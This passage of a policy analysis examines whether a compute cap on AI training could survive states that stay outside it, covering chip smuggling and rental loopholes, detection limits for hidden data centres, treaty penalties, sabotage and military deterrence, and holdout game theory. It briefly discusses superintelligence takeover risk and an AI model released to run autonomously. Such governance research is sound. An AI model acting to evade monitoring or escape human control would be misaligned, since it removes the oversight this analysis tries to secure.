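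The number of chips involved is uncertain, though one chip industry source told Reuters it was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought the chips at scale. Tom's Hardware (2026) suggested these purchases could help explain a 366% jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but companies from other countries were also buying chips for Malaysian data centres.

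An estimate from a single anonymous source could be far off. If it was roughly right, and the true number was 200,000 chips no better than H100s, a single cluster of them all could have done 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours and 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. But the chips were probably spread among several companies and sites.

The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* notes that it targeted future shipments and did not take back existing hardware. A short gap in a control can therefore have effects for as long as the chips last.

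American officials created this gap by moving a paragraph in their regulations and then deciding not to enforce the document containing that change. No third-party state had to act. A cap that depended on national laws in more than a hundred countries would give officials many more chances to make a similar mistake.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI counts only chips that entered China, so its figures exclude computing that Chinese customers rent abroad.

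Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to dismiss. That sum would have bought about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or fewer if they came in complete servers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to significantly undermine American controls.

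China is a much bigger and richer market for smugglers than any likely holdout from a cap, but a holdout would need far fewer chips to break the proposed limit. A thousand would be enough to do so in a 29-day run, while the median estimate is that smugglers brought about 660,000 into China.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on rented chips without importing them, by sending its data and instructions over the internet to someone else's data centre and downloading the trained model. American export controls were not designed for this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

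The Bureau of Industry and Security changed course in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will give certain companies "significant" computing power, whether directly or through a middleman. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what a social media user sees next.

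According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 758 H100s. The rule counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to work as one.

It also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if the chips arrived for another purpose. An exporter that can't identify a data centre's customers must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Operators that plan to expand will worry about this more than those that already have all the chips they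 need.

The threshold suits an export control much better than it would suit a cap. A Chinese company that stayed just below it, with 758 chips, would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule should keep the company from training a leading model on one rented cluster. But those chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, so members of the proposed cap would have to set a limit many times lower.

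The rule may also face a legal challenge. The bureau had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the bureau thought it needed the extra powers. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of older rental arrangements open to dispute.

Enforcement will depend heavily on host states, because American officials can't inspect a Malaysian data centre on their own to find out who is renting it. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their exports to the United States or their access to chips. Malaysia seems inclined to cooperate. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Straits Times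 reported that Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", but the rule had been in force for only one day, too short a time for him to have much evidence.

Chip rental could help a future cap. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to use cloud services, which keep chips together in large data centres that inspectors can find. A state that has only rented chips would also have none of its own if it later refused to join. Designers of a cap may therefore prefer a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data centre to many small chip owners, even though that tenant worries export-control officials today.

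### Chips made at home

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance, partly because Nvidia's official exports to China had paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

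Manufacturing is a large part of China's problem, since most of the AI processors that SMIC makes on its older machines don't work. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". He has a political interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's figures support his claim.

China makes too few AI chips to catch up with American developers but more than enough to exceed the proposed cap. For every ten million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes this year, Huawei would make up to 400,000. If those ran as one cluster at the efficiency assumed above, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. An agreement with China as a leading member would cover these chips. If China left, it could keep training with new chips of its own, which no other likely outsider could do for a long time.

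How long another state would need depends mainly on whether the supplier states helped. Even with decades of experience and the full support of its suppliers, TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its Arizona plant to making advanced chips there. A state without that help would also have to develop its own chipmaking machines. China started with large factories, thousands of engineers and a huge home market, but ASML estimated in late 2024 that it was still at least a decade behind. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Fifteen to twenty years is a reasonable guess for a determined newcomer, and most states would never succeed.

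A state could instead design a chip and pay a foreign factory to make it, but the November rule makes this harder too. According to Holland & Knight, only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of US partner countries can get the "authorized" status that lets a factory ship their advanced chips without a licence. Israeli companies are excluded unless the United States has already approved them individually.

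An outsider could also use older technology. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has about an eighth of an H100's rated peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Eight thousand V100s could in principle do the work of a thousand H100s, using over three times as much electricity. Only a handful of companies can make a chip like the V100, but members would have to watch their older factories as well as TSMC's newest ones.

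### Waiting for outside chips to wear out

Supporters of a cap can reply that chips outside the agreement will last only a few years. If members cut off new supplies, they might only have to wait for the existing chips to wear out.

Cutting off new chips works well for export controls because the target is in a race. A company that can't buy new chips falls behind competitors who keep buying more, even if all its old ones still work. Under a cap, the leading developers have stopped, so an outsider with old chips only needs enough of them to pass a fixed limit.

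Better algorithms can also make up for chips that fail. If *s* is the share of chips that still work after a year, and *a* is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls in that year, the stock's useful power changes by a factor of *s* × *a*. If a fifth of the chips fail annually and the compute needed falls to a third, the factor is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. After three years, a state that began with 1,000 chips would have 512 left, but they could do what about 14,000 could have done at the start. At that rate of progress, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to keep the stock from becoming more useful.

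If restrictions on research held progress to 10% a year, the factor would be 0.88, and after ten years the stock would have just over a quarter of its original power. The argument from ageing therefore depends on stopping algorithmic research, including outside the agreement. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, which he thinks may be feasible because relatively few people can advance the field. He also warns that they could move to states that refuse to cooperate. If they moved to a compute haven, the research they published there would help everyone with unmonitored chips.

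A government that expected a cap could also stockpile spare chips. To keep 1,000 H100s running for ten years if a fifth of those running failed each year, it would need about 2,000 more in storage, where they should deteriorate much more slowly than in use. All 3,000 would cost about $94 million at 2025 prices. Barnett lists such stockpiling among the ways governments could themselves make later controls impossible. A broad treaty usually takes years of public negotiation, which would give governments plenty of time to stockpile.

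### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse verification; developers subvert chip monitoring; deterrence is too weak; AI companies gain too much influence |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes |
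| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute; someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can run autonomously |

The ratings are his own judgement, and his employer wants a halt. He gives no probabilities and does not test the ratings against past cases. In the table, he rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, but in the text he writes that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Chips in a few hidden government sites would be easier to recover, since a government that changed its mind could open the sites, but thousands of small private owners would be much harder to find.

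The rating for states that refuse verification understates the risk. A state that refuses now can later agree to inspections and hand over the chips it bought in the meantime. But if it had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have no reliable way to confirm that it had deleted every copy.

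## What members can offer to or impose on outsiders

A government that refuses inspections may still join later if members offer it enough benefits for joining or penalize it enough for staying out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on this when it argues that a halt can start without every state. Its coalition would need the United States, China, the countries that control key links in the chip supply chain, and any others that already hold very large numbers of AI chips. Those members would stop selling chips to everyone else, watch for outside projects, and let other states join later.

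The team accepts many of the objections to the agreement. One outside project could nullify it, and even harmless outsiders cost money to monitor. A small country may not want to join while there are few members to share the cost. Companies in outside states could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their own governments against the agreement. Reluctance could spread this way unless the rewards for joining and the penalties for staying out outweigh it.

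### Rewards and penalties in the draft treaty

| Tool | Where the draft has it | Effect on a state outside |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised compute | Articles I, V and VII | Only members may run large AI clusters, under inspection |
| Denial of chips and equipment | Article VI | Members presume that they will refuse any sale |
| Import bans on AI services | No article of its own | Outside companies lose members' customers |
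| Duty not to assist | Article VIII | Members' citizens may not fund, teach or join banned research |
| Protective actions | Article XII | Members may go from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes |

Article VI covers much more than AI chips. Members would also need permission from the Coalition Technical Body to sell a non-party any other chip made at 28 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. A country that stayed out could run short of ordinary electronics even if it had no interest in AI. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the rule covers chips inside finished products such as phones.

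The main reward for joining is access to supervised compute. A member can keep running large clusters under inspection, use the coalition's own clusters for approved work, and get technical help if it is poor. But much of this only lifts a penalty that the agreement created, since the country could buy chips freely before. The reward is also weaker if outsiders can get compute without joining, and Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent time on members' monitored chips. Inspectors can still monitor rented chips, but renting gives outsiders less reason to join. According to the draft's notes, members could ban rentals if they had to.

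The agreement is designed to be hard to leave. Under Article XV, a member that gives notice must hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, over the next twelve months. After that, members can still take protective actions against it, as they can against any other non-party. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for the surrender of equipment. If South Korea joined and later withdrew, it would have to give up the factories that earn much of its export income, so its government might decide that staying out was safer.

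Scher and colleagues mention other ways to keep members from withdrawing. The United States and China could each have a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. Or members could put key data centres in third countries, which would seize them if the owner withdrew. Those host states would then have leverage over the two leading powers that no outsider has now.

### Trade bans and the Montreal Protocol

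The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force in 1989, and an amendment added a ban on exports to non-parties. From 1993 members also had to refuse non-parties' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other goods containing the chemicals. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the same limits.

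Members also offered money. In 1990 they set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which sold cars and refrigerators to members, also joined in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money. Companies such as DuPont had also developed substitutes that they wanted to sell, so compliance cost less than governments had feared. Members rarely had to use the bans, which could mean either that the threat worked or that the treaty was cheap to join.

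The protocol's negotiators had considered banning imports of goods that outsiders made with the banned chemicals but that no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Members concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs. The proposed import ban on AI services has the same problem, because a service's answers carry no record of how much compute went into training the model. Members of an AI agreement could instead ban every AI service from non-parties, which is easier to enforce but also punishes companies that stayed under the limit.

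In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus modelled how penalising outsiders affects membership. In his model, 15 regions choose whether to join a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. Members also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. Without a tariff, no club held together. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside.

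The penalty has to grow with what members ask of a newcomer. Suppose a country sells members $200 billion of goods a year. A 3% tariff costs its exporters at most $6 billion a year, because they could keep selling and absorb the whole tariff. If the country's planned data centres would earn $2 billion a year, it is better off joining. If its government believes that an unrestricted AI project could earn $50 billion, the tariff is far too small to persuade it. Most states are probably in the first position, which helps a coalition that wants broad membership, but the coalition has most reason to worry about the few in the second.

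Nordhaus also assumed that countries would change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation against it. Given China's record with rare earths, that assumption is risky for a club China has not joined, though safer for one it helps to lead.

### What denial achieved against nuclear holdouts

The MIRI team would like at least to match the membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today, and the treaty usually gets part of the credit, although four of the nine are outside it.

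| State | How it got the means | What other states did later |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | A French reactor, begun before the treaty existed | Imposed no lasting penalty |
| India | A Canadian reactor and American heavy water | Cut off most nuclear supplies after its 1974 test, then exempted it in 2008 |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge designs, European parts and Chinese help | The United States cut off aid in 1990 and resumed it after September 2001 |
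| North Korea | Soviet training and a published British reactor design | Imposed UN sanctions from 2006, which remain in force |

India's test showed exporters that a reactor sold for peaceful purposes could supply material for a bomb. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and keeps common rules on nuclear exports. From 1992 the group required buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, which made nuclear imports harder for holdouts. But it exempted India in 2008 because the United States wanted India as a partner. The United States had also let sanctions on Pakistan lapse when it needed help in Afghanistan. A large country outside a compute agreement could reasonably expect that members would eventually want something from it too.

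Denying nuclear technology to Pakistan did delay its weapons programme. The programme started in 1972 and did not test a weapon until 1998, though Pakistan could probably have built one by the late 1980s. A delay of fifteen years would be valuable to an agreement that needs time for safety research. Nuclear denial started from a stronger position, however, because hardly any holdout already had a stock of weapons-grade material, whereas a state outside a compute agreement may have tens of thousands of chips when the agreement begins.

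North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that Article XV may fail. The nuclear treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it one day before it would have taken effect, and in January 2003 declared that it had only one day left to serve. It kept its reactor and fuel. Scher and colleagues themselves cite the case as evidence that penalties did not stop a determined state. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to dismantle its data centres for inspectors during the notice period.

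### People who take their knowledge abroad

Pakistan got its centrifuge designs from Abdul Qadeer Khan, whom the Netherlands had let in. He worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, and returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

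Article VIII, in the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, prohibits members from assisting banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The MIRI team wants this ban to apply to members' citizens wherever they go, so that a researcher who moves to a non-member country risks arrest on returning home. Treaties bind governments, so each member would have to write the ban into its own criminal law.

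Such laws can work quickly on people who want to keep their citizenship. In October 2022 the United States forbade its citizens and residents to help make advanced chips in China without a licence, and American engineers began leaving Chinese factories within days. The laws are less effective against someone who intends to stay away, as Khan did. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant training budget. A rich holdout needs only a few of them. Members can also compete for these people, as the United States did for weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union when a 1992 law offered them up to 750 visas.

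### Stopping chips on the way

In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, a ship without a flag, and found North Korean Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. Yemen had bought them. No law forbade the sale, so the United States let the cargo go.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative five months later. More than a hundred states have since agreed to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their components. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or new legal powers. Its members search cargo in their own ports and waters and on ships that fly their flags. On the high seas, a warship usually needs permission from the flag state to board a merchant ship, so the United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other large registries to get permission faster. In October 2003 Germany persuaded the owner of the *BBC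 China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to divert it to Italy for a search. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December, partly because of the search, but it had already been negotiating for months.

A compute coalition would have the same powers and gaps. Selling AI chips breaks no general rule of international law, and a non-party has made no promise not to buy them. Members could inspect a cargo aircraft that landed to refuel, but they would have no general right to force one down over the ocean. Since two or three aircraft can carry ten thousand H100s, a seller that is outside the agreement and has a direct air route would be very hard to stop. China has stayed out of the initiative and questioned its legality, but as a leader of the cap it would have to support the kind of searches it has long opposed.

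### How small a hidden data centre could be

Members can punish a violation only if they find it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three jobs: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute.

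Satellites can find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It draws some 10 megawatts and sheds the heat through cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis.

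Detection methods may also work less well against a government that hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A non-party can also block two of the better methods by refusing to let aircraft fly over its territory and by stopping its electricity company from sharing customer records, but members can use satellites without its consent.

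Sales records narrow the search for chips, although knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips with no known owner.

These limits matter more when the compute ceiling is lower. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak rate would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in 56 hours, which is less time than members would need to agree on what a satellite image showed. The same chips would take about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling in a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and others wrote after his 2023 draft treaty, would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, which the same chips would need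 more than six years to reach. A higher ceiling gives members far more time to find a violator, but it also allows much more powerful models.

### Sabotage and military force

Some strategists would rely on sabotage without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack and, if that fails, bomb the data centre. Each state holds back because it expects the others to act. The three want governments to spell out this escalation ladder in advance and to build large data centres away from cities.

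Whether a threat like this deters anyone depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose a government would gain *G* if its secret project succeeded and lose *D* if members found and destroyed it in time, which has probability *p*. The project is a bad bet only if *D* is greater than *G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 90% chance of detection, a loss just over one-ninth of the gain is enough. At 30%, the loss has to be more than twice the gain. For a site in the range that satellites tend to miss, members would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of some chips.

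The idea was also designed for rivals that can hurt each other. A small holdout could sabotage few, if any, American or Chinese data centres in return, so members would simply be coercing it.

Article XII of the draft treaty would authorise similar actions under certain conditions. Members should act only as a last resort, do only what is necessary and proportionate, and state publicly what would end the action. They may not use it to seize territory or change a government. But any single member may act on "credible evidence" without a vote, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Under Article II, unauthorised training beyond the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-party that trained a model at 10^24 FLOP, a scale that several companies passed years ago, could therefore become a target.

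International law offers little justification for a member that attacks a non-party. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state, except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but very few would extend it to a training run whose danger experts dispute. Members can promise under Article XII not to retaliate against each other for protective actions, but they cannot waive a non-party's rights, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Governments that came to believe this would probably act even if their lawyers advised that it was illegal.

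Past attacks on nuclear sites had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Iraq then built a larger programme in secret, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, wrecked many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. When they attacked again in February 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which shows that even a state without nuclear weapons can seriously harm others during a war.

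Data centres are easier to damage than buried centrifuges because they need outside power and cooling. But they may also be easier to replace if the owner has spare chips, and a strike does not destroy copies of the weights already stored elsewhere.

Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Article XII makes no exception for them, but members surely would. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but chose to negotiate, and nobody has attacked the country's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test in 2006. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025, though the fighting stopped after four days. Leaders who ordered a strike on a data centre in Pakistan or Russia could not count on the conflict staying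 that limited, and they would be risking a nuclear war to prevent a danger that might not be real. Against these holdouts, members would in practice have to rely on denial, bargaining and covert sabotage.

### Two blocs that compete for members

The United States and China are already recruiting other countries into separate groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. It offers members shared investment and encourages them to coordinate their export controls, but doesn't require them to. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, followed in July 2026. Its 29 founders include Russia and Pakistan, and it offers members downloadable models and a say in AI standards.

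Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation within three weeks. By October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It has cheap electricity and minerals that chipmakers need, and the United States and China both pay for access. Its government has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia for a "data center valley", while Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, as The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reported. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat told the newspaper. Indonesia is also looking for benefits from both sides, and Singapore was considering joining the Chinese organisation in October.

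On 14 August Reuters described a draft State Department letter that would bar the 35 signatories of a looser American statement on AI from combining Pax Silica with rival initiatives, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The draft was undated and did not name China, and the department would not comment. No public evidence has emerged that the department sent the letter, and Kazakhstan was still in both groups two months later.

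The United States has since tried to tighten the group by agreement. On 15 November it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and promised working groups on supply chains and security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Singapore signed, but Kazakhstan did not, and no reason has been published. Taiwan and the members of the European Union did not sign either, so the declaration does not cover the makers of the most advanced chips or of the machines that print them.

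A rival patron weakens both rewards and penalties. Suppose joining a compute cap would bring a country $3 billion a year in supervised compute and help, staying out would cost it $5 billion in penalties, and membership would mean giving up AI projects worth $6 billion. With no other patron, joining is worth $8 billion, more than the $6 billion it gives up, so the country should join. If a rival power would supply 40% of the same compute to an outsider and cover 40% of its losses, joining is worth only $4.8 billion, and the country stays out. Just over 25% would have been enough to keep it out. To get the country to join despite the rival's 40% support, members would have to raise the combined value of their rewards and penalties from $8 billion to just over $10 billion.

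China has sold Pakistan nuclear reactors despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, arguing that an older contract allowed it. Early found that sanctions rarely succeed once a target has substantial outside help. China could do less for a client in AI because it makes too few advanced chips to equip many countries, but it can still provide open models, money and diplomatic protection. AidData, a research group in Virginia, counts at least 77 low- and middle-income countries where Chinese state grants or loans have supported AI-related projects.

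### If both patrons back the cap

Under a joint American and Chinese cap, the two blocs would recruit countries to the cap instead of competing with each other. Together they have 53 members, counting Kazakhstan once. The United States and China could each bring in governments that distrust the other, and a country that refused to join would lose access to chips and markets on both sides. In the example above, outside help would fall from 40% to nearly nothing. Russia might still protect a holdout politically, but it has few advanced chips to supply.

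Countries like Kazakhstan would lose much of their bargaining power, since neither patron would need to outbid the other. Some might rush to secure data centres and long contracts beforehand, adding to the unmonitored chips that members would later have to find.

The patrons might also keep protecting their clients from inside the agreement. Under the draft, the Executive Council must reach consensus to approve a challenge inspection or to find that a member has broken the rules. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Israel, and China could block one in Pakistan. The other power could still act alone under Article XII, but it would then be attacking a state under its partner's protection, and the cap would probably not survive. A promise of protection could be worth nearly as much to a client of either power after the agreement as a place in the rival bloc was before it.

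## Whether one determined outsider can defeat an agreement

A common objection to halting AI development is that one country outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint pointless. The argument has four premises:

1. Some capable state will stay out.
2. That state can get enough compute.
3. The members cannot stop it in time.
4. Members who foresee this will leave, or will never join.

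The claim that one outsider can defeat an agreement is more convincing if a single advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe or give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks one uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone. Someone who agrees will think that the outsider needs only enough compute for one successful training run and that members must stop it before that run ends, and will expect members to panic at the thought of losing their lead. Someone who expects AI to become powerful gradually will think that the outsider needs enough chips to build and run competitive systems for years, and that members have about as long to respond.

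Many researchers doubt that one system would be so important. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the idea that whoever wins the race gains a decisive advantage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will change the world slowly, like electricity, because institutions take decades to adopt new technology. A typical machine-learning researcher considers catastrophe unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

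However, the first premise is less plausible if the outsider also fears catastrophe. A government that shared MIRI's view would have little reason to build something that would probably destroy it too. The argument therefore works only if the outsider disagrees with the members about the danger or thinks it can control a system they can't.

### Why a capable state might stay out

Economists have studied holdouts mostly in environmental treaties. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no member gains by breaking the rules. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the problem. (Scott Barrett, an economist, is not the Peter Barnett who works at MIRI.)

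*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model of identical countries to explain why a treaty can end up with few members. Suppose restraint lowers a country's own payoff by 10 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 4. Two members would each lose 2, but three would each gain 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would get nothing, so it does better to stay. A fourth country gets 12 by staying out and only 6 by joining. The treaty therefore ends up with three members, although if ten countries all joined, each would gain 30.

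Barrett finds that nearly all the world's countries will join such a treaty only when they have little to gain from it. In the model, when 200 countries each lose 10 by restraining themselves, all of them join only if each one's restraint is worth about 0.05 to each of the others. Each country's net gain is then at most about 0.05.

Negotiators can try to escape this with a minimum participation rule. If the treaty among ten countries lapses whenever membership falls below eight, each of eight members would stay, because leaving would reduce its gain from 22 to nothing. But if one left anyway, the other seven would each gain 18 by continuing, so they would want to scrap the rule. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries that made it would still want to carry it out. Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice (2009) modelled countries that choose the minimum themselves,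 and found that these countries would adopt a binding minimum but form only a partial coalition. Members of a compute cap would face the same credibility problem, since the United States and China would be unlikely to resume a race they both feared just because Brazil had declined to join.

A halt to dangerous AI also differs from the treaties in this model, where each extra member adds the same benefit. If one project anywhere could cause a catastrophe, most of the benefit arrives only when every capable state takes part. Smallpox eradication had this structure, because every other country had to keep vaccinating until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. A state that believes in the danger has less reason to stay out of such an agreement, because its own project would destroy the safety it hoped to gain from other states' restraint. But some governments will probably see advanced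 AI as worth pursuing, whereas none wanted smallpox to keep spreading.

Few states are both able and willing to stay out of an agreement, which is the best objection to the first premise. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and the MIRI team notes that most other countries with many chips depend heavily on trade with one or both. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies this theory to space debris, notes that coalitions can be larger when countries differ in their costs and benefits. Barnett warns that this advantage could fade if AI development spreads to more countries and fewer of them are clearly aligned with either power.

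### Enough compute for what?

An outsider could easily train a model above the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, but several companies had done so by 2025 without a catastrophe. To overtake the members, an outsider would have to surpass models trained with more than a hundred times that much compute.

That requirement will fall as algorithms improve, and even the slowest rate Barnett reports would close a hundredfold gap in just over four years. The MIRI team replies that a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset the members' advantage. But it might not have to do all of that research itself, because a few leading researchers might move there. An outsider that stole a member's best model would start out even with that member and could use its own compute to improve the model.

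### Whether members could stop it in time

The final training run might last only days or weeks, so members who waited until it began would probably be too late to stop it. They might also see the run coming and do nothing. Barnett accepts that leaders may be unwilling to use force.

But the outsider has to collect chips, recruit researchers and test its methods on smaller models long before its final training run, and members can interfere at any of these stages. Barnett also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. This is plausible when enforcement means refusing to sell chips, but much less so when it means bombing a nuclear-armed state, because the risk of war is far more serious than the financial cost of stopping a company at home.

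### When a member should leave

Suppose an agreement that holds is worth *C* to a government, an open race is worth *R*, and being overtaken by an outsider while it waits is worth *S*. If the chance of being overtaken is *q*, staying in the agreement is worth (1 − *q*)*C* + *qS* on average. The government should stay as long as this is at least *R*, which is true when *q* is at most (*C* − *R*)/(*C* − *S*).

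With *C* = 1, *R* = 0.4 and *S* = −1, the threshold is 0.6/2, or 30%. If the government fears the race itself and sets *R* at −0.5, the threshold rises to 75%.

Fear of catastrophe can therefore lead a member either to leave the agreement or to stay in it. Suppose a member thinks an outsider's success would be a disaster worth −3. If it still values the race at 0.4, it should leave once the outsider's chance of success passes 15%. If it thinks the race would end almost as badly, at −2.5, it should stay until that chance reaches 87.5%. A member that expects any developer to lose control of superintelligence gains very little by joining the race. A member is most likely to leave if it trusts its own developers but distrusts the outsider's.

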